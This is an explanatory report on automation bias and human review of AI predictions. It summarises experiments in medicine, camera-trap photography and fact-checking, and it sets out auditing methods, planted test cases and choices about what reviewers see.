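Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied how such an answer affects people who could decline to respond. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their language model nearly always got wrong.

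In the first experiment, people without access to the model declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. Among participants not paid for accuracy, those with access answered 9.2% of questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for those without. In the experiment that measured confidence, those with access averaged 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for those without.

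Putting money at stake helped a little. In the last experiment, the model's answer appeared automatically, and some participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one. When people saw the model's answer, they declined 7% of questions with money at stake and 1% without. When they had no model, they declined 39% with money at stake and 35% without.

These experiments had proper comparison groups, so they are convincing evidence of the effect when the advice is wrong. Nobody has tested whether the effect is as large when the advice is usually right. When 98.3% of predictions are right, accepting nearly all of them is sensible, and the harm comes only from accepting the few that are wrong.

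The International AI Safety Report also cites *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves so they could control which were wrong. Some participants only had to reject a wrong figure, while others also had to enter the right one. The second group made fewer corrections and let more errors through, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, compared with 66% for the first group).

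People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth made no clear difference, and neither did showing participants three wrong figures at the start. Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. An auditor may therefore catch careless-looking mistakes easily and still miss plausible ones. The experiment cannot show how well people would have done without suggestions, because everyone in it saw them.

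### Medical readers and missing control groups

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. Clinically, it mattered whether the percentage was above or below 25%, the level needed for one type of DNA test. In 38 of 560 cases (7%), an expert whose first estimate was on the correct side of 25% moved to the wrong side after seeing a mistaken AI estimate. In 29 cases, an expert moved from the wrong side to the correct one after seeing a correct AI estimate.

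The experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average with the software, so it was useful overall, even though it did slightly more harm than good by this count. Average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 on a five-point scale. A ten-second limit did not make these reversals more common, but it increased the average error of the resulting estimates from 19 to 28 percentage points.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026) also reports a rise in confidence, among ten trainee radiologists reading mammograms. The trainees read the scans alone, then reassessed them at least four weeks later with access to the software's output and their own first answers. Their confidence rose in 16.7% of 2,230 readings and fell in 2.6%. When the software found nothing, trainees lowered their level of suspicion in 67 readings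 and raised it in 12. In 325 readings only their confidence changed, and in 271 of these they said it changed because they trusted the software over their first judgement. The software also clearly helped trainees recognise suspicious cases. Of the breasts that experts rated as suspicious, trainees rated 72% as suspicious when reading alone and 82% with the software.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection* (Gonzalez-Valenzuela, Vu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the problem of strong predictions, because its software marked suspected tooth decay and left every other surface unmarked. In this dental study, 18 students, dentists and dental radiologists examined 369 tooth surfaces on X-rays. The software alone found only 55% of the lesions.

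| | Lesions found alone | Lesions found with software |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 59% | 60% |
| Dentists | 72% | 64% |
| Dental radiologists | 78% | 70% |

Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues suggest that people may have looked less closely at surfaces the software had not marked. All three groups also raised fewer false alarms, and the overall accuracy of the dentists and radiologists did not change significantly. Confidence rose for both right and wrong answers.

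In all three medical studies, the round without software always came first, and nobody did a second round without it. Some of the changes could therefore come from practice or from the ordinary variation between two readings of the same image.

Experts may also be less prone to automation bias than the people in many experiments. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that several studies that found the bias used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake. Three studies in which experts did something close to their real work found much weaker evidence of the bias, and four others that used experts on suitable tasks found none.

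*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice, and could then change their answer. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The cadets were already better at the task, with 77% accuracy in practice rounds compared with 52% for the public, so their training in AI may not explain the difference.

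The dental radiologists were also experts, yet they found fewer lesions with the software. Expertise may help people more in catching a wrong answer they can see than in noticing a problem that isn't indicated on the screen.

### Fast reading in PRAIM

Radiologists in the PRAIM screening study typically read scans tagged as normal in about half the time they spent on scans with no prediction. Complacency could explain this, but the tagged scans must also have been easier on average, since the software had selected them for their lack of suspicious features. Both explanations are probably partly true, but the study can't separate them because it has no reading times without the software.

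A clinic could test whether the tag makes radiologists read faster by hiding it on a random share of these scans and seeing if they take longer over them. It would be much harder to learn whether faster reading leads to more deaths. In PRAIM, radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 of these scans with the tag and 2.3 without. A trial would need about 280,000 such scans in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming that difference.

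### Auditing a random sample

For most users, the practical remedy is an audit: somebody takes a random sample of strong predictions and finds the true answers. In the shared example, a sample of 300 from the 8,700 would contain about five errors. The chance that a sample contains none is approximately

chance of no errors = (1 − error rate)^(sample size)

If the error rate is 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 predictions is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A user who finds none can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. At the example's true rate of 1.7%, about one in 200 such audits would find no errors.

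Finding five errors gives a fairly rough estimate, since the true error rate could be from 0.5% to 3.9%. Auditing 50 predictions a day for 30 days would give a sample of 1,500 with about 26 errors and narrow the range to 1.1–2.5%. It would also spread the work out and give earlier warning if the rate changes.

An audit is also the only way to learn what share of the errors the flag catches. Reviewers who see only weak predictions know they found 350 errors, but not whether that is most of them. If they estimate from the audit that the strong predictions contain another 150, the flag catches 350 of 500, or 70%.

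A simple random sample can miss a high error rate in a small group. In the earlier example, the model got 90 of 370 strong predictions wrong for one group. A sample of 300 strong predictions would include only about 13 from that group, about three of them wrong. Auditing 100 from the group separately would find about 24 errors. Estimating the overall error rate then requires weighting the group by its true size.

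### Planted test cases and deciding first

The calculation above assumes that the auditor catches every error, which the experiments on automation bias make doubtful. When an audit finds nothing, the upper limit on the error rate, at 95% confidence, is roughly

upper limit = 3 / (sample size × share of errors the auditor catches)

If the auditor catches only half the errors, finding none in 300 puts the rate below 2%, not 1%.

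The operator can measure the share of confident errors an auditor catches by planting test cases. These are past inputs on which the model was confidently wrong, marked as strong and added to the stream. Airport security does the same when it inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. If an auditor catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the share is about 60%, though with so few cases it could be anywhere from 36% to 81%.

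Staff should know that the operator uses planted cases, and the system must remove these cases before anyone acts on the result. They should also be rare, because people who expect frequent errors look harder than usual. Planted cases based only on errors that someone has already noticed may be easier to spot than errors nobody has found.

Auditors can also decide each case before they see the model's answer. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022), people searched for rare cancers with computer prompts. They missed fewer cancers in a "confirm" mode, where they used the prompts to check their search, than when the prompts appeared automatically. They missed 21% in the confirm mode and 32% in an "interactive" mode, although those two figures come from separate experiments. False alarms did not increase.

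Deciding first does not remove the bias, since some of the cadets and pathologists gave a right answer before they saw the AI's and then switched to a wrong one. The system should therefore store the auditor's first answer and send any disagreement with the model to a second person. This is feasible for 50 strong predictions a day, but not for all 8,700.

### The cost of looking where little is wrong

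Auditing strong predictions takes time and finds few errors. A reviewer has to check about 58 strong predictions to find one error, but fewer than four weak ones. Suppose correcting an error is worth the effort of 20 reviews. An audit of 300 strong predictions would then correct five errors, worth about 100 reviews, so it would not be justified under Chow's rule.

But Chow's rule requires an error rate, and only an audit can show whether the figure for strong predictions is still right. Suppose a new camera raised it from 1.7% to 8% without causing more flags. The strong predictions would then contain about 700 errors a day, and reviewing every strong prediction instead of none would save the cost of about 5,200 reviews per day. An audit of 300 strong predictions would find about 24 errors instead of five. A net cost of 200 reviews is reasonable for that warning, and a daily sample of 50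 has a net cost of only about 33.

The objection is stronger where errors do little harm, as with a wrong tag on a wildlife photograph, and a few dozen checks a month may be enough there. It is also partly valid where the correct answers become known without checks. A supplier will usually complain if software misreads an invoice and the customer pays too little, but may not report an overpayment, so it is still worth checking a small random sample.

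## Whether reviewers judge flagged cases better than the model does

In the shared example, deferral raises accuracy only if reviewers are more accurate than the model on weak predictions, of which it gets 73% right. They may not be, because cases that are hard for the model are often hard for people too. For example, an animal on the horizon can be hard for both to identify because it fills only a few pixels.

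Many estimates of what deferral can achieve, including the German breast-screening simulation, combine software output with decisions that people made earlier, without the software. They assume that people decide deferred cases the same way they decide any others. Two experiments tested this assumption, and it did not hold in either.

### The camera-trap experiment

Camera traps photograph whatever sets off their motion sensor, and about seven in ten of the pictures contain no animal. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, built a system to filter the empty pictures out of a large collection from the Serengeti. A group of models scores each image from 0 to 1 for the presence of an animal, and the system defers images that score between two thresholds to a person. The team chose thresholds that deferred about 1% of images, which would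 take about three hours a month to review, compared with about 300 hours for all of them.

The thresholds picked out the doubtful images well. On about 150,000 test images, the models were right on 97.8% of those they kept and 57.7% of the 1,297 they deferred. Individual volunteers had been right on 96% of the images used to tune the system, so giving the deferred images to people seemed likely to improve accuracy.

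The team then recruited 198 people online and asked them to say whether each of 80 deferred images contained an animal. Participants first had a short practice session with ten images, and the model was right on nine of them. Each participant saw 20 images with each kind of message.

| Message | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56% |
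| The model deferred, and its prediction | about 59% |

The approximate figures are derived from combined averages in the study. Telling people only that the model had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, but also showing them the model's prediction cancelled most of that gain. Bondi and colleagues think participants took the deferral message to mean that the image was difficult and concentrated harder, but the study did not record response times.

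### How wrong predictions misled people

When the model was wrong about an image, participants who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time. Accuracy under the other messages averaged 50.6%, which is about chance. Compared with showing no message, showing a wrong prediction lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points, while showing a right one raised it by only 5.1.

The difference arises because the images that were hard for the model were also hard for people. Without any message, participants' answers already matched the model's on 69.6% of the images it got right, but on 44.9% of those it got wrong. Showing a correct prediction could therefore change fewer answers. People were also more easily swayed when they were unsure. Seeing the prediction increased agreement with the model by 11.6 points when their confidence was low and by 4.5 points when it was high.

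These figures allow a rough estimate of when a prediction is worth showing. If the model is right on a share s of the deferred images, showing its prediction changes accuracy by

5.1 × s − 8.7 × (1 − s) percentage points

This is positive when s is above 63%. People would lose a little under one point at 57.7%, the model's real accuracy on deferred images, and gain a little over one at 73%, as in the shared example. The estimate assumes that people would not follow a better model more readily than this one, and it applies to people who have not been told that the model deferred.

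The experimenters chose the 80 images so that the model was right on half of them. Its predictions were therefore no better than chance, which is a harsher condition than real use. The participants were lay people with little practice, and only two experts took the same survey. Both experts did better when told that the model had deferred, but the other effects varied. Bondi and colleagues doubt that the exact pattern will hold for other data or more expert reviewers.

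The experiment supports deferral itself less than its headline result suggests. Without seeing the prediction, participants were right on 66.3% of the images the model got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. Weighting these by the model's accuracy gives about 60%, only two points better than the model. Nobody could have predicted this 60% from the volunteers' 96%, though experienced reviewers might do much better.

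### A hospital test with some predictions withheld

Hiding a weak prediction can itself cause errors. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 259 hospital clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, based on real case records. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination of these, and the software gave a separate score for each. One group saw every score. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of each doubtful score, but still saw the rest.

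The table covers only the scores that the software withheld from the second group.

| | Treatment decisions correct | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| All scores shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Doubtful scores withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the scores eliminated the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed treatments. The clinicians may have read a missing score as a sign that the patient did not have the disease, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it wasn't one. They may also have paid more attention to the diseases whose scores they could see. Neither could happen in the camera-trap experiment, which had only one question per image.

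Clinicians who had used such software before seemed to cope better when scores were withheld. Their rate of missed treatments rose by 2 points, compared with 13 points for the others. However, this comparison was exploratory, and the two groups also differed in age and profession.

The experimenters used the true diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold, and about 89% of those scores were wrong. A real flag marks many more correct predictions, so the study probably overstates the harm of showing flagged predictions. Its finding about missed treatments does not depend on how many of the withheld scores were wrong, because the clinicians never saw them. A clinic that defers one item in a list should check whether staff start to overlook that item.

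### When most flagged cases belong to one class

The mix of cases that reviewers receive also affects their judgments. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) showed 226 people 150 images of galaxies each and asked whether each galaxy was smooth. All the images came from a set that a learning-to-defer system had passed to humans, and the experimenters varied only the proportions in the mix.

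| Images sent | Accuracy on smooth | Accuracy on non-smooth | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% smooth | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 10% smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

(The approximate figures are calculated from the others.) People did worse on whichever class was more common and better on the rare one. A simple average of the two classes therefore hardly changed, but nine in ten of the images they judged came from the class they were now worse at.

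This is the reverse of the better-known prevalence effect, in which airport screeners and radiologists miss things that seldom appear. Pesenti and colleagues suspect a "test-taker's effect", in which students who have answered B several times in a row doubt the next B because they expect the answers to be mixed. In the two lopsided groups, participants who changed their answer after a long run of identical ones were wrong more often than those who changed after a short run. The length of the run did not have this effect in the balanced group. Participants received no feedback, and nobody had told them what mix to expect.

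Deferral rules can easily send reviewers a disproportionate share of one class. In one set of chest X-rays, only about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When three common rules each deferred 10% of all images, they deferred 38% to 48% of those showing a collapsed lung. A model is less confident about a rare class because it was trained on few examples of it.

Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the deferred cases may be unevenly distributed. Their study did not test this, but it takes almost no effort. Mixing in the strong predictions chosen for audit would also give reviewers a more varied set of cases.

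### Errors that people and models share

A second opinion can correct a mistake only if it doesn't repeat it. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) measure this overlap by the correlation between a person's errors and a model's. Correlated errors also limit machine checks. They argue that above some level of correlation, no rule for combining the two answers and their stated confidence can beat the better of the two alone. Their formula for that level is approximate, but we can illustrate the idea by counting cases in the shared example.

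Suppose again that a reviewer makes 130 mistakes on the 1,300 weak cases. The table shows how many of them the model would share.

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Only the reviewer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 95 |
| 0.2 | 70 | 60 |
| 0.4 | 104 | 26 |
| 0.55 | 130 | 0 |

The reviewer is equally accurate in every row. At a correlation of 0.4, a referee who settled every disagreement correctly would remove only 26 of the 130 mistakes. At 0.55, the highest correlation possible with these error rates, the referee would have nothing to correct, so showing the prediction would not help.

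The correlation in the camera-trap experiment works out to only about 0.16. People there failed to correct the model's errors mainly because they were guessing on the images it got wrong. Guo and colleagues' argument also doesn't cover discussion, in which two parties may reach an answer that neither had at the start.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

If a reviewer and a model settle disagreements by following whichever is more confident, the result can be less accurate than either alone, even if both are perfectly calibrated. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves a more general result about fixed rules that turn two stated probabilities into one answer, for questions with two possible answers. If such a rule is never less accurate than the less accurate party in any situation, it must always follow the same party, except when the other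 is completely certain.

The following example has 24 photographs. The middle columns give each party's probability that there is an animal.

| Photographs | Truth | Person | Model | More confident party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Empty | 40% | 70% | Wrong |
| 2 | Animal | 40% | 100% | Right |
| 7 | Animal | 100% | 70% | Right |
| 3 | Empty | 70% | 40% | Wrong |
| 2 | Animal | 100% | 40% | Right |
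| 7 | Animal | 70% | 100% | Right |

The person and the model are both calibrated. For example, the person gives ten photographs a 70% chance of containing an animal, and seven of them do. Each alone gets 19 of the 24 photographs right, but following whichever is more confident gets only 18 right, as does averaging their probabilities.

The problem is the six photographs where one party gives 40% and the other 70%. The 70% is correct on average over all the photographs that receive it, but not over these six. Someone who had kept records of both parties' answers would know that this combination always means an empty photograph, and could get all 24 right. A good rule for combining the parties' answers needs data on how they behave together, and calibration only describes each party separately.

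The theorem shows that bad situations exist, but not how common they are. It has an exception that is useful in practice: one party can make all the decisions while the other overrides only obvious errors, such as an "empty" label on a photograph of an elephant. This is safe as long as the second party is never wrong when it intervenes. Being 95% sure is not enough, because the cases it overrides may be the ones where the first party had good reason to disagree.

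### When a good opinion cannot change the decision

A reviewer can know something the model does not and still not be worth asking. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, point out that an opinion has practical value only if it could change what somebody does. They call the relevant quantity boundary regret:

boundary regret = value of the best action given the opinion − value of the model's action given the opinion

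Its average over the opinions a reviewer might give equals the value of asking the reviewer, before subtracting the cost of the review. A computer has checked the proof.

Suppose a model puts a patient's chance of pneumonia at 30%. A radiologist will call the X-ray suspicious in 40% of such cases, which raises the chance to 60%. In the rest, the radiologist will call it clear, which lowers the chance to 10%. A correct decision is worth 1, or 5 where it has extra weight in the table.

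| What matters most | Treat if the chance is above | Model's action | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equally | 50% | Don't treat | 0.08 |
| Treating the sick (worth 5) | 17% | Treat | 0.24 |
| Sparing the healthy (worth 5) | 83% | Don't treat | 0 |

In the first row, a suspicious reading changes the decision and raises its value from 0.4 to 0.6, so asking the radiologist is worth 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. In the last row, even a suspicious reading leaves the chance below 83%, so asking makes no difference to the patient, even though the radiologist's skill is the same in every row.

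Shah and colleagues tested whether the radiologists' opinions that most improved a model's probabilities were also the most useful for decisions. They used 500 chest X-rays and examined each combination of five radiologists and five findings. When both kinds of correct decision counted equally, the opinions that improved the probabilities most also tended to be the most useful. The correlation between improvement and boundary regret across cases was positive in all 25 combinations and averaged 0.48. When sparing a healthy patient counted five times as much as catching a sick one, the radiologist's opinions had no estimated value for decisions in 18 of the 25 combinations. Even among the tenth of cases where radiologist and model disagreed most, the radiologist's opinion had no estimated value in 97%.

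The researchers also compared ways to choose which 10% of cases to review. When both kinds of decision counted equally, picking cases by expected boundary regret gained 8.8 correct decisions per 100 cases. Picking those closest to the decision threshold, as an ordinary confidence flag does, gained 7.4 and required no data on the reviewers. Picking at random gained 3.9. Each radiologist's four colleagues supplied the "true" answers by majority vote, so these figures depend on those colleagues being right.

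### What pooled experiments found

In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. They measured differences in performance with Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. A value of 0.5 counts as a medium-sized effect. People with AI did better than people alone (0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.23). *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) repeats an example from that analysis in which the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%.

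The average combined two opposite results, which matters for flagged cases. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), people and AI together did better than people alone where people were stronger than the AI (0.46), but worse than the AI alone where the AI was stronger (−0.54). *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the losses came in decision tasks, while content-creation tasks showed gains, and that the experiments from 2022–23, taken alone, showed no clear overall effect.

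Most of the AI systems in that analysis predate generative AI, so it is now mainly of historical interest. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a self-updating version by the same three researchers, in which AI agents find and read the papers. Its October results cover 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because few experiments tested the AI by itself.

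Neither analysis looked separately at cases that a model had flagged. Still, the 2024 split suggests that seeing the model's prediction can help a reviewer who is better than the model on weak cases, and that a weaker reviewer may make good predictions worse. The newer analysis also found better results when people and AI divided the work, as they do in deferral, but that comparison was exploratory and may reflect other differences between the experiments.

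### When to show the prediction

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested ways of dividing a fact-checking task between people and an AI. The best policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and sent the rest to people along with its assessment. Results were statistically indistinguishable when people didn't see the assessment. People gave the AI's assessments too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own knowledge.

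Showing weak predictions was harmless in the fact-checking study but harmful in the camera-trap experiment. One likely reason is that the fact-checkers saw a calibrated probability, while the people looking at photographs saw only a label. Reviewers can tell from a probability of 55% how little to rely on the prediction, but they can't tell that from a label like "no animal present".

An operator should therefore hide the prediction from reviewers at first if the model is little better than chance on its flagged cases, or if reviewers have nothing to check the prediction against. Reviewers should still see a message that the model has deferred, much like the advice in the uncertain zone of the mammography study. The wording should make clear that a deferral is not a negative result.

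Showing the reviewer the model's prediction makes more sense when it is usually right, when it comes with a calibrated probability, and when the reviewer can check it against the input or an outside record. If there is time, the reviewer can decide first and see the prediction afterwards.

Human review can also add less as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues ran their experiment with GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, and people added value. In a 2026 revision, they estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol instead, the best policy would send far fewer cases to people and be only negligibly more accurate than letting the model decide every case.

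### Measuring an organisation's own reviewers

Most organisations can check whether their reviewers judge flagged cases better than the model does, because the model has usually made a prediction on each deferred case even if nobody saw it. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) shows that the effect of deferral is then easy to calculate. The organisation records whether the reviewer and the model were each right on every deferred case. The reviewers' accuracy minus the model's is the accuracy gained or lost by deferring those cases.

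Suppose a company finds the true answers for 200 weak cases in the shared example. If the reviewer is right and the model wrong on 49 of them, and the reverse is true on 15, the reviewer is ahead by 34 cases, or 17 percentage points, with a margin of error of about seven points. The true answers must come from a source other than the reviewer, such as a later outcome or a panel of experts, because a reviewer judged against their own decisions will always appear to be right.

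Sometimes the model's predictions on deferred cases are unavailable, for example because a vendor will not release them to an auditor. Palomba and colleagues suggest comparing cases just on either side of the deferral threshold. These should be about equally hard, so a jump in accuracy at the threshold shows the effect of handing cases to a person there. The effect may be quite different for the most doubtful cases, which are far from the threshold.

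To choose what reviewers should see, the organisation can randomly assign flagged cases to different displays, such as a bare deferral message or the prediction with its probability. For an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point loss, like the one among clinicians who saw wrong scores, it would need about 260 cases per display. Detecting a 3.5-point gain, like the one from the deferral message, would take about 3,000. The organisation should count misses and false alarms separately, because overall accuracy would have obscured much of what happened in the hospital study. It should also repeat the measurement after the model or the mix of cases changes, and include cases from late in the working day, when reviewers are tired.
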